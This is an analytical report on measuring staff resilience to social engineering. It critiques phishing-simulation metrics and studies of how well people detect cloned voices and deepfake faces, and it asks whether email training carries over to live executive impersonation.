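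*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks (2018)* argues for counting only people who opened the email. Its experiment tested a warning inside the message, which people who hadn't checked their inbox could not have seen. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how persuasive an email is once someone reads it. But an employer usually wants to know how many of its staff would click, so it should divide the number who clicked by the number of emails sent, as Dawkins and Jacobs do.

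Counting only opened emails can reverse the result of a fair trial. Suppose a company sends an email to 1,000 trained and 1,000 untrained employees. Of the trained employees, 400 open it and 100 click. Of the untrained employees, 600 open it and 120 click. The trained group has a lower click rate per email sent (10% against 12%) but a higher one per email opened (25% against 20%). The second rate leaves out the employees who learned from the training to delete the email unread.

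Open rates are also unreliable, because platforms usually rely on a tiny image to detect when an email is opened, and many email programs block that image. It is better to start with all emails sent and remove those that could not have reached anyone, using the same rule for every group. Ho and colleagues, for instance, removed employees who never logged in to their email during the trial.

### Totals that can only rise

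The share of San Diego employees who had clicked at least once reached 56%. This share is cumulative and can never fall, so a chart of it would make the workforce look steadily worse even if employees' behaviour did not change. If clicks were pure chance, at the trial's average rate of about 13% per email, roughly two thirds of employees would click at least once in eight emails.

Similarly, in the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, participants clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of participants clicked at least once.

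The cumulative figure helps show what a patient criminal could achieve, and Ho and colleagues use it to argue that avoiding one phishing email is weak evidence that someone will avoid the next. Reports should never give this figure without the number of tests. If everyone has a 10% chance of clicking on each email, 34% of staff will click at least once at a company that sends four tests a year, compared with 72% at one that sends 12. The second company will look much worse, although its staff are equally careful.

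### Odds ratios are not risks

Ho and colleagues describe their odds ratio of 0.905 as meaning that trained employees were 9.5% less likely to fail. Strictly, it means that their odds of failing were 9.5% lower. To convert an odds ratio R into a click rate, start with the untrained rate p:

trained rate = R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

At San Diego's click rates, this makes trained employees about 8% less likely to click, so the mistake hardly matters there. It matters more when many people click. An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers a click rate of 5% to 2.6%, a reduction of nearly half, but it lowers a rate of 60% to 43%, a reduction of only 29%. Anyone given an odds ratio by a supplier should ask for the two click rates as well.

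### A click is not a loss

Some reports multiply the number of clicks by the average cost of a breach and present the result as the company's financial exposure, or as the savings from training.

A click can be harmful by itself if the page installs malicious software, but in many attacks the victim has to do something more, such as enter a password. The share of people who do so after clicking varies a lot, so no fixed rate can be used to estimate stolen passwords from clicks, let alone losses. Hydari and colleagues reported that people clicked on 12.5% of all emails and entered login details in 3.0% of the cases where this was possible. In the first exercise by Gamisch and Pöhn, 26% clicked and 17% entered data. The 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues recorded nearly three dangerous actions for every four clicks.

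A platform should record how far each person went, and the company should find out what a stolen password would have given access to. Joan's case doesn't fit this measure, because she never clicked a malicious link.

### Low click rates from easy tests

Many companies set a target for the click rate, and Rozema and Davis point out that any company can reach a target of around 2% by sending easy emails. San Diego could have met it by sending only its two emails about accounts and passwords. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a security manager who has to explain every bad result to the board will hesitate before sending the holiday email again.

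Steves and colleagues give two other reasons a click rate may be low: the email may have been irrelevant to most people's work, or too similar to an earlier test. In all these cases, the workforce looks safe but could still be fooled by a skilled criminal.

The company can guard against this by fixing the mix of test emails at the start of the year and having someone who isn't judged on the results choose them. Some of the emails should copy real attacks that got past the filter. The report should show each email next to its click rate, so the board can see whether a 2% click rate came from a plausible message from human resources or a prize draw in bad English.

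### What reporting adds, and how it can mislead

An employee who doesn't click may have recognised the phishing email, ignored it or been on holiday. Reporting the email is much better evidence that the employee recognised it, and it also gives the security team a chance to protect everyone else.

The speed of reporting matters. Rozema and Davis found that half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For nine of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. That lead would help only if the company could remove the email from other inboxes in that time. Rozema and Davis also compared this measure between trained and untrained groups, but with so few emails the differences mean little. A single visit from a link scanner could count as the first click and reverse the result for an email.

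Reports tend to come from a minority of people. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, people who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. A reporting rate of 10% could therefore mean that everyone reports occasionally or that the same few people report everything.

Hydari and colleagues also measure "safe handling", which means reporting an email without clicking on it. This is a reasonable standard for individual caution, but it puts someone who clicks, realises the mistake and reports it two minutes later in the same category as someone who clicks and stays silent. That report is still very useful to the company, so it is better to show reports before and after a click separately.

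The reporting rate can rise for reasons that have little to do with vigilance. Obvious phishing emails are easier to report as well as to avoid. Colleagues warn each other that a test is under way, and some people learn to recognise the platform's emails. In the study by Gamisch and Pöhn, one employee spotted a test from the parameters in its web address. Staff may also begin reporting anything unfamiliar, including genuine invoices. The company should therefore count false reports too, and compare reports of tests with reports of real phishing.

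The reporting rate can also be too low, because the platform counts employees who press the report button but not those who phone the help desk. Ho and colleagues left reporting out of the San Diego analysis because staff could report in several ways. If a company introduces a button and tells people to stop phoning, its reporting rate will rise even if no more people report emails than before.

Ratios make these problems worse. Gamisch and Pöhn divide the reporting rate by the share of people who entered data and call the result a resilience factor. Their seminar group scored 9.0 because 36% reported and 4% entered data. The group had about 28 people, so that 4% was one person. If one more person had entered data, the score would have roughly halved, and if nobody had, it would have been infinite. A company where 40% report and 20% enter data also gets the same score as one where 2% report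 and 1% enter data, although their problems are very different. Showing both rates is more informative than showing their ratio.

### Reading one dashboard

The following example is invented. An insurance broker with 600 employees ran six phishing tests last year. Its training supplier compares the first test, in March, with the last, in November, and presents these results to the board:

- The click rate fell from 18% to 4%, an improvement of 78%.
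- Of the employees who received embedded training in March, 93% did not click in November.
- The reporting rate tripled, from 8% to 24%.
- Over the year, 35% of employees clicked at least once.
- The programme prevented losses of $1.26 million.

The broker's head of finance asks for the underlying records, starting with the emails. The March email was about a change to holiday policy, and the November one was a clumsy notice about an expiring password. The results are not comparable, so the "78%" has no clear meaning.

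The March figure is also wrong. The mail filter made 36 of the 108 recorded clicks, all within five seconds of delivery, so 72 people clicked, or 12%. In November the filter quarantined 100 of the 600 emails, so 500 people received one and 24 of them clicked, or 4.8%.

To get a fair comparison, the broker sends a new version of the holiday email to 200 randomly chosen employees in December, and 22 of them (11%) click, compared with 12% in March. A difference of one percentage point in a group this size could easily be due to chance. Even if the drop were real, the broker couldn't credit it to the course without an untrained group for comparison.

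The head of finance compares the 93% with the same figure for everyone else, which is higher. Of the 108 people whom the platform recorded as clicking in March, eight clicked in November, so 93% avoided clicking. Of the other 492, who had no lesson in March, 16 clicked, so 97% avoided clicking. This doesn't show that the lesson did harm, since the people who clicked in March were probably more likely to click all along. Also, 36 of the 108 people counted as trained never saw the lesson, because only the filter had opened their links.

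Reporting improved, though by less than the supplier claims. In March, 48 people used the reporting button and 18 phoned the help desk, together 11% of those who received the email. In November there were 144 reports, but 54 arrived after a team leader posted a warning about the test in the company chat. The other 90 equal 18% of recipients. Some of the rise is probably because the November email was easier to spot. The broker could find out how much by counting the reports on the December holiday email.

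The 35% of staff who clicked at least once across the six tests is an unremarkable share. The average click rate was 8% per test, and if every employee had an independent 8% chance of clicking each time, about 39% would click at least once.

The supplier calculated the savings by multiplying the 84 fewer recorded clicks by $15,000. The records show that 12 of 600 people entered a password in March and 10 of 500 in November, or 2% both times. Entering a password is the step that would have let a criminal in, and the broker's staff were as likely to do it in November as in March, even though the November email was easier to recognise as phishing.

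## Judging whether staff can recognise a cloned voice or face

The pump company could not have learned from clicks and passwords whether Joan would trust a voice on the phone. A company worried about calls like hers may want to play staff some recordings and ask which are synthetic. The test is cheap, and researchers have run many versions of it. People usually do better than guessing. The most quoted score is the share of fakes they catch, but that share can stay the same or even rise while they get worse at telling real from fake.

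### Suspicion can hide a loss of skill

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, used an online guessing game. In each round, players heard one clip, which was equally likely to be real or fake, and saw the correct answer after guessing. 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. Müller and Choong copied the game from an earlier study, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), in which 472 people judged fakes from 13 systems.

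Players caught 71.2% of the fakes in 2026, compared with 72.9% in 2021, even though cloning had improved a lot. But they also accepted only 64.1% of the real clips as real, down from 72.7%.

A fake that the listener calls fake is a hit, and a real clip that the listener calls fake is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore 100% minus the accuracy on real speech, which makes it 27.3% in 2021 and 35.9% in 2026. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F together give sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), as in the German phishing study. They also give bias, written c, which measures the answer someone leans towards when unsure:

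c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means no leaning, and a negative c means a leaning towards "fake".

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| False alarms | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| z(H) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| z(F) | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias, c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The figures fit the first claim but not the second. If people had only become more suspicious, their hit rate would have risen along with their false-alarm rate. A listener with the sensitivity of 2021 and the false-alarm rate of 2026 would catch 80% of fakes, not 71%. Sensitivity fell by about a quarter, but the hit rate doesn't reflect this because people also became more suspicious.

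Some of the change may come from differences in the clips. Two of the three collections that supplied the real speech in 2026 didn't exist in 2021, and a poor recording of a real person can easily sound fake. The d′ values here are also rough, because they come from averages over all players.

The game also plays the harder fakes more often, to avoid wasting rounds on obvious ones. The chance of hearing a given system is roughly proportional to the share of its fakes that players miss. If players catch 90% of one system's fakes and 50% of another's, the game will play the second system five times as often, and the overall hit rate will be 57% rather than the plain average of 70%. The 2021 game used the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the fall in sensitivity. But the rule does mean that 71.2% is not the share of fakes people would catch if every system turned up equally often.

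For an employer, the results for particular kinds of system are more useful than the average. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from one research collection but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can rent. Assuming the same false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.65 for commercial voices, roughly half the 2021 figure for all systems. Older results, such as the 73% detection rate among 529 listeners in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), come from tests of voices that a criminal would have little reason to use now.

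Smaller studies have found even lower scores. In Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners identified synthetic voices as AI-generated about 60% of the time. In Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 people marked the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic, and detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

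The lowest figure comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 listeners heard the openings of 16 scam calls and got 37.5% right. The paper gives a d′ near zero, meaning that the listeners heard no difference between real and synthetic voices. But with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, 37.5% correct implies a d′ of −0.64 or lower, which would mean that they heard a difference but mistook which voices were synthetic. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human ones, so its result is better evidence about those four voices than about scam calls in general. The human speakers were hired online to read a script and may have sounded stilted.

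### What a flagged call is worth

A listener's verdict is much less useful in an office than in the listening game, because half of the clips in the game are fake but almost no office calls are.

Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake and staff are as accurate as the players of 2026. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake, and staff flag 71 of them. They also flag 35.9% of the 99,900 real calls, which is 35,864. Of the 35,935 calls they flag, about one in 500 is fake.

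With b for the share of calls that are fake, the general formula is:

share of flagged calls that are fake = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, since nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably too high for most companies. The table shows results for different listeners at that same rate.

| Who judges the calls | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Flagged calls that are fake |
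|---|---|---|---|
| Players in 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1 in 375 |
| Players in 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 1 in 505 |
| Players in 2026, if much less suspicious | 8% | 1% | 1 in 126 |
| Detection software | 94.5% | 5.5% | 1 in 59 |

No finance department would tolerate flagging a third of its calls, so staff would soon learn to treat doubtful calls as real. In the third row, people with a d′ of 0.92 flag only 1% of real calls and catch 8% of the fakes. People at work probably behave more like this than like players in the game, because employees who rarely or never meet a fake have no reason to stay suspicious.

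The software in the last row is the detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game. If its average accuracy of 94.5% applies equally to real and fake speech, 58 of every 59 alarms would still be false. The detector was also weaker on one of the newer kinds of speech system, catching 83.7% of its fakes, and Müller and Choong warn that detectors often do badly on systems that are new to them.

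An employee's judgment that a voice is fake is more useful when the call is already suspect. At the 2026 accuracies, that judgment roughly doubles the odds that the voice is fake, because listeners judged 71.2% of cloned voices to be fake but also 35.9% of real ones. Suppose that one in three calls like Joan's, in which the boss wants a secret payment to a new account, is fraudulent and uses a clone. The chance of fraud then rises from 33% to 50% if the voice sounds fake to the employee, and falls to 18% if it sounds real. Joan's call was much more suspicious for what the caller requested than for anything she could have heard in the voice. Even an 18% chance of fraud is far too high to send $480,000 without a call-back.

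### Does it help to know the speaker?

Most listening tests use strangers' voices. Joan had heard her chief executive at every staff meeting for six years, so she might have noticed details that a stranger would miss. To deceive her, a clone has to sound like him as well as sound human.

The study by Tang and Groh tests this second kind of likeness. Its 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "different people" 41% of the time. This is less useful as a defence than it sounds, because they gave the same answer 31% of the time when both were real recordings of one speaker from different occasions. People's voices vary from day to day, and listeners often mistake this variation for a different speaker.

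| What listeners heard | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

An employee who thinks "that doesn't sound like him" is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to be hearing a clone as to be hearing the real man on a day when he sounds different. Other clones have been more convincing. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time.

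All the speakers in Tang and Groh's study were public figures, but in 78% of the judgments the listener didn't pick the speaker's name from a short list, so the results mostly describe unfamiliar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, suggests that listeners who know a speaker well may be harder to fool. People have detailed, robust memories of partners' and friends' voices, but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly. The voice of a chief executive whom an employee hears once a month probably falls somewhere in between.

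Direct tests with familiar voices are few and small. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked 28 Spanish listeners to judge real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they said they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which familiarity raised accuracy from about 50% to about 80%. The two results are hard to reconcile, although "familiar" can mean anything from having seen someone on television to living with them.

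In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the office situation by cloning the voices of two people the 17 listeners knew. Listeners correctly matched a real sentence with a cloned one from the same speaker 85% of the time, compared with 92% for pairs of real sentences. Listeners answered about a tenth of a second faster when they knew the speaker, but were not significantly more accurate.

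This casts doubt on whether knowing a colleague's voice helps staff recognise a clone, though 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers also chose the best clone of each sentence, and each sentence had only six words. A criminal can choose the best clone for a voicemail but not during a live conversation.

### Training that only makes people suspicious

A supplier could offer the pump company a course in spotting fakes. Suppose staff catch 70% of fakes and wrongly flag 30% of real clips before the course, and catch 90% and wrongly flag 60% after it. The supplier can truthfully advertise a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of fakes caught, but d′ has fallen slightly, from 1.05 to 1.03. Staff now say "fake" more often, which they could have done without a course, but they are no better at telling fakes from real clips.

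Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Thirty listeners judged 297 sentences, spent about 12 minutes hearing voices labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged another 297. Average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for the better clones and from 0.51 to 0.76 for a rougher set, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Listeners did become clearly more inclined to answer "AI".

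The extra suspicion made sense in that laboratory, because two thirds of the sentences were synthetic and the labels may have taught listeners to expect that. The same suspicion would mainly produce false alarms in an office.

The experiment also recorded electrical activity in the listeners' brains. After the training, their brains responded to human and synthetic speech differently in new ways, even though their answers had hardly improved. Erscoi and Kinnunen found something similar in behaviour. Their listeners' ratings of sound quality varied with how much of a recording was synthetic, even when the listeners failed to point out the synthetic parts. People may therefore pick up differences that they don't yet know how to use. Longer training might teach them, but neither study tried it.

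A classroom study suggests that teaching people what to listen for isn't enough. Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, tested American undergraduates on 20 clips. A month later, some classes had a 15-to-20-minute lesson on pitch, pauses, breathing, the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t", and overall sound quality, while others got only a short article about deepfakes. After another month, everyone repeated the test.

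| Change in accuracy | Lesson in listening cues (99 students) | Short reading (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | +1 point | +4 points |
| Real clips | +3 points | +10 points |
| Fake clips | 0 points | +3 points |

The lesson worked no better than the reading, and possibly worse. Students who had the lesson became less likely to answer "unsure", but not much more likely to be right. When they returned to clips they had been unsure about, they called most of them fake, so they were right about 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real clips.

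The reading may not have helped, though. Whole classes received one treatment or the other, and the researchers chose classes whose teachers already knew their work. Everyone heard the same clips twice, and there was no comparison group that got neither the lesson nor the reading. Only four of the 20 clips were real, so the 10-point gain on those is less than half a clip per student. The other 16 were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 80%.

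*Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (Janeja and Mallinson, 2024), a later article on the wider problem by two of the researchers, describes their pilot result as an increase in students' certainty. That description is accurate, but it is dangerous to teach people who approve payments to be more certain without making them more accurate.

### Training that improves discrimination

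The best evidence that people can learn to spot fakes comes from still pictures. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people to recognise computer-generated faces. They randomly assigned each person to one of five image generators and one of two kinds of training. The general course consisted of a five-minute video about flaws common to many generators, such as odd skin, mismatched earrings and blurred edges, followed by ten practice questions. The specific course was shorter and covered only the generator that had made the faces in that person's test.

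The table shows the share of single pictures, half of them real, that people judged correctly before and after training.

| Generator | General course | Specific course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

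The specific course raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across the five generators, and the general course by 3.2. After the general course, people in three of the five groups were also more likely to reject real photographs, so the course had partly taught them to be more suspicious. The specific course did not significantly increase such mistakes.

A second test in the same study removes the effect of general suspicion on scores. Participants see a real face and a fake one side by side and choose which is real, so distrusting every face does not help. Scores still rose by an average of about 8 points after the general course and 12 after the specific one. At least some of the improvement was therefore in telling real from fake.

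It is less certain how much of the improvement the training caused, because everyone in the study took one of the two courses. Without an untrained group, there is no way to tell how much people would have improved from practice or from an easier second set of pictures. The comparison between the courses is fair, because people were randomly assigned to them and both groups saw the same pictures. But employers can't provide the course that worked better, because it requires knowing in advance which generator a criminal will use.

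The faces were also of people who don't exist. Joan's successor is more likely to see a video in which a real colleague's face has been placed over a stranger's. That produces different flaws, and she would have no still picture to enlarge.

Videos with sound are harder to judge. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 20 real and 20 fake videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same 40 videos in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Participants identified 61% of the fakes, up from 51%, while the share of real videos they called fake stayed at about 25%. The d′ calculated from these averages rose from 0.72 to 0.95, so the gain did not come only from greater suspicion.

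The improvement may have come from memory instead. Someone who remembered the right answers to five of the 40 videos, and judged the rest as before, would improve from 63.3% to 67.9%. But memory alone should also have reduced the false alarms, and it didn't, so perhaps people remembered some answers and also became a little more suspicious.

The study has no proper test on unseen videos, but one result hints that the feedback did not teach a general skill. After their 80 judgments with feedback, the same people judged a second collection of videos and got 59.5% right on first viewing, less than they had scored at the very start. The second collection may have been harder, but we might still expect a general skill to show in that score.

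The participants overestimated their accuracy. After the first collection they rated their confidence at 78% on average, but their accuracy over both viewings was 66%. The gap was similar in the second collection, and more confident people were no more accurate than the rest. An employee's certainty that the face on the screen was genuine is therefore weak evidence that it was.

Practice with feedback helped slightly in the large listening game too. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20 rounds. Only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing by round 50, so some of the rise may come from weaker players giving up sooner. Mai and colleagues also found that hearing examples beforehand improved results only slightly.

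### How long the training lasts

Guo and colleagues invited all 524 participants back after five months, and 342 returned and retook the test without seeing the training material. None of the 20 comparisons showed a significant fall in accuracy. The German office did much worse with phishing emails, losing about half of the gain within four months.

The evidence is a little weaker than it seems. The retest used the same pictures as the test straight after training, and more than a third of participants had dropped out, perhaps including those who had found the task hardest. Those who returned were spread over ten groups of roughly 34 people, so a real loss could go unnoticed. In one group, accuracy on the side-by-side test fell from 76% to 69%, which was not statistically significant. The group had started at about 62%, so it may have lost half of what it had gained.

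The largest rise was among people who took the general course and judged single pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They went from 80% straight after training to 86% five months later, but their group had scored 88% before the course. A natural explanation is that the course made them too suspicious and the suspicion later wore off.

Guo and colleagues added 20 new pictures to the follow-up to address the problem of repeated ones. They report a similar pattern for the new pictures, but treat this result as only descriptive because the new pictures may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The skill probably lasts for several months in people who know they are taking a test. No comparable evidence exists for voices. The students who learned the listening cues took their second test a month after the lesson, but they had improved so little by then that there was hardly any gain to retain.

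### What recorded clips leave out

All these tests told people that some of what they would hear or see was fake, a warning Joan didn't get. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the instructions, the listeners' mood and the labels on the recordings, and found no main effect on detection. But all 47 listeners knew they were looking for synthetic speech, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would detect it if the possibility hadn't occurred to them. They would presumably do worse, because someone who isn't looking for fakes behaves like the trusting listener who catches 8% of them.

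A phone line also changes the sound, usually by carrying a narrower range of frequencies than a good recording and compressing what remains. This can remove the faint hiss or metallic edge that reveals a clone, or make a real voice sound artificial. Participants in the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues listened through earphones in quiet or soundproofed rooms. Players of the online game used their own equipment, but not telephones.

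Conversation could make a cloned voice easier to detect. Test clips last seconds, while Joan's call lasted several minutes, which gave flaws in the clone more chances to show. The Spanish listeners got 66% right on interviews and 55% on audiobooks, probably because hesitations and half-finished words are harder to imitate than careful reading. That advantage may not last, because the listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotional tone, and the synthetic voices had all of them.

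Conversation also takes up attention. Someone who is following a story about an acquisition, writing down account details and trying not to annoy the boss has little attention left for how the consonants sound. No study here measured detection under that kind of pressure, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the pressure seems unlikely to improve detection.

There is even less evidence for live video. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested interactive checks against live face swaps, but used software to judge the results. The study involved six volunteers, two face-swapping tools and three rooms in daylight, and the researcher set the software's thresholds using recordings of the researcher's own face. It can help people who design such checks, but it doesn't measure how often an employee would notice that a colleague's face was false. For now, any claim that staff can spot deepfakes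 on video calls rests on evidence from recorded clips, most of which show strangers.

Noticing something odd occasionally saves money. Janeja and Mallinson describe a 2021 call about a $40 million investment in the company Ozy Media, during which a team at the bank Goldman Sachs thought one voice sounded digitally altered. They were right to be suspicious, and the impersonation failed. But like the other publicised cases, this one doesn't show how often people notice impersonations.

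### Scoring a recognition test

A company that still wants to test recognition can easily avoid the worst mistakes by including at least as many real clips as fake ones and reporting hits and false alarms separately. A single accuracy figure depends on the mix of real and fake clips. With the 2026 hit and false-alarm rates, the same listeners would score 70% on a test with 16 fake clips and four real ones, but 66% with four fake and 16 real.

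Side-by-side questions measure skill well because staff can't raise their score by being suspicious of every clip. But they overstate how well people would do on a call, where nobody has a genuine recording of the boss to compare. Single clips are closer to the real task, so it makes sense to use both.

To judge a course, the company should use new clips from a system the course didn't cover, play them through an ordinary phone line, and give the same clips to a randomly chosen group that hasn't taken the course yet. It could also clone the voices of a few managers, with their consent, to see whether the managers' own staff spot the fakes better than strangers do. If trained staff catch more fakes than untrained staff and flag no more real clips, they have learned something. If both rates are higher among trained staff, the company should calculate d′ before it pays the supplier.

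## Deciding how far phishing evidence applies to live impersonation

The pump company has plenty of results from simulated phishing emails and none from simulated calls. Many organisations are in the same position and use the email results as a guide to both. They assume that a workforce with a low click rate will also resist a caller, and that training which reduces clicks will also reduce payments to people posing as executives. The second assumption is about transfer, which means that what people learn in one setting changes what they do in another.

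Nobody seems to have tested either assumption directly. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial in which trained and untrained employees received live calls with a cloned voice or a fake face. The nearest evidence comes from recordings, automated calls, calls by human strangers and suppliers' own tests.

### How a call differs from an email

In the table, "too hopeful" means that email results probably make staff look more resistant to live impersonation than they are, and "too gloomy" means the reverse.

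| Feature | Phishing email | Live impersonation | Email evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think | The employee can leave it until later | The caller expects an answer now | Too hopeful |
| Known person's authority | Usually a department or company name | The boss's own voice or face | Too hopeful |
| Interaction | Usually none | Each side can question the other | Probably too hopeful |
| Who is targeted | Nearly all staff | A few people with access or money | Irrelevant, unless split by role |
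| Action asked for | A click | A payment, password or code | Too gloomy |
| Trace left to report | A message that staff can forward | A memory and perhaps a false number | Too hopeful |
| Checks that follow | Mostly technical | Call-back, second approval, the bank | Too gloomy about losses |

Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, who studied telephone scams, argue that calls can work better than emails partly because people in a live conversation feel pressed to respond quickly. But this pressure matters most when the caller wants something the employee can give on the spot, such as a password. In Joan's case, more than three hours passed between the false chief executive's call and the transfer. She had time to check, but the caller had told her not to talk to anyone.

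A familiar voice is a bigger change. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* points out that people tend to treat recognising someone as proof of identity. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Aburrous and colleagues that gives some idea of how much familiarity can help an attacker. Female employees contacted 50 co-workers who knew them and got online banking usernames and passwords from 32%. The callers were who they said they were, so a clone could hardly have sounded more convincing. But no strangers made the same request for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 32% came from knowing the caller.

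Live interaction can help either the caller or the employee. The alleged New York script included answers to doubts an employee might raise, while the Ferrari executive exposed his caller by asking one question about a book. I expect interaction to favour the caller more often, because only the caller has prepared for the conversation.

The company-wide click rate mostly covers people whom no criminal would ring about a payment. Results for the finance team alone are more relevant, but the people who fall for emails may not be the ones who fall for calls. *Psychological manipulation*, an article from the British security research centre CREST, compares several experiments in deceiving employees. Length of service affected who was deceived in the email experiment but not in the others.

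Two differences between clicking a link and making a payment lead the email evidence to overstate how vulnerable organisations are to live impersonation. Clicking takes a second and feels harmless, whereas most people who would click would not send $480,000 to a stranger's account. A payment also has to get past other people, as the investment bank's back office showed. Nobody has measured how large any of these differences are, so there is no way to convert a click rate into the chance that someone impersonating an executive gets paid.

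### The arguments for and against transfer

The case for applying phishing evidence to live impersonation is that fraudsters use the same pressures on every channel: the request is urgent, secret and seems to come from somebody important. An employee who has learned to stop and ask why something must happen today can do so on the phone as well. Simulated phishing also gives people practice in reporting, so they already know whom to tell when they get a strange call. If this is right, email is the cheapest way to train staff for live impersonation too.

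The mindfulness trial by Jensen and colleagues, which taught people to pause, fits this argument best. But according to Hydari and colleagues, the final test for the 355 university students, faculty and staff was a phishing simulation that asked for their login details, so the trial doesn't show whether people would also pause during a phone call.

*Deepfake Voice Fraud*, a page by the security company Polygraf AI, recounts an encouraging anecdote about LastPass, which makes a password manager. An employee received WhatsApp audio messages in a clone of the chief executive's voice, noticed the unusual channel and the late hour, and reported the messages. Those warning signs work however good the clone is. But we don't know whether training helped, and a recorded message leaves more time to think than a call.

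Phishing evidence may not apply to live impersonation because phishing courses mostly teach people to check sender addresses and links, and a call has neither. Someone who has learned to spot fraud by misspelt addresses may even find a familiar voice reassuring. Teaching people to listen for vocal cues probably wouldn't help for long, because speech software can increasingly reproduce the cues that Bhatti and colleagues' listeners used.

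Phishing training doesn't always carry over even from one email to another. At San Diego, trained staff did better than the control group on an email about a login account, but no better on one about vacation policy. Hydari and colleagues likewise found that people's mistakes carried over more between similar lures than between different ones. Email training therefore seems unlikely to carry over easily to a live conversation with someone impersonating the boss.

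### What happened when researchers rang people at work

Tu and colleagues ran the largest test on real employees. In 2017 they sent automated calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University. They used ten versions of a scam, each sent to 300 numbers. A recorded message asked the person to press 1, then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a digit, not which one.

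148 people entered something. Tu and colleagues exclude 37 who said afterwards that the call hadn't convinced them, and count the remaining 111, or 3.7% of the numbers called, as "possibly tricked". The rate ranged from 0.33% for a message about an unclaimed tax refund to 10.33% for a payroll message that also displayed the name of a plausible university office.

Warnings about one phone scam seem to have taught people about it without making them equally careful about another. Two versions of the call in the name of the US tax authority tricked 3 people out of 600, while two in the name of an invented university payroll office tricked 39 out of 600. Most of those who explained why they rejected the tax calls said that the tax authority doesn't make calls like this or that they had heard of the scam. Newspapers and the tax authority had repeatedly warned about it.

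Another explanation is that a payroll message sounds more plausible on a work phone. The payroll calls also showed a local area code, while those two tax versions showed a Washington one. The area code can't be the whole reason, because a tax version with a local code tricked only 2%, compared with 7% for the matching payroll version. A few people rejected the payroll calls because the university wouldn't ask for such things by phone, so they had a more general rule in mind. I think the result favours narrow learning but doesn't prove it.

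The 3.7% includes calls that reached voicemail, as most did, so the share among people who listened must be much higher. Of the 256 who pressed 1 to continue, 43% were possibly tricked, although pressing 1 already shows some willingness to believe the message. The recipients never spoke to a caller, so the experiment leaves out the live pressure that distinguishes impersonation from phishing.

In the experiment, the university's journalism school spotted the calls within three hours and had emailed a warning to all its staff within four and a half, though it didn't tell the help desk, which was waiting for reports. Such warnings are possible when a scammer calls thousands of people, but they wouldn't protect someone who was the only target, because nobody else would have received a call to report.

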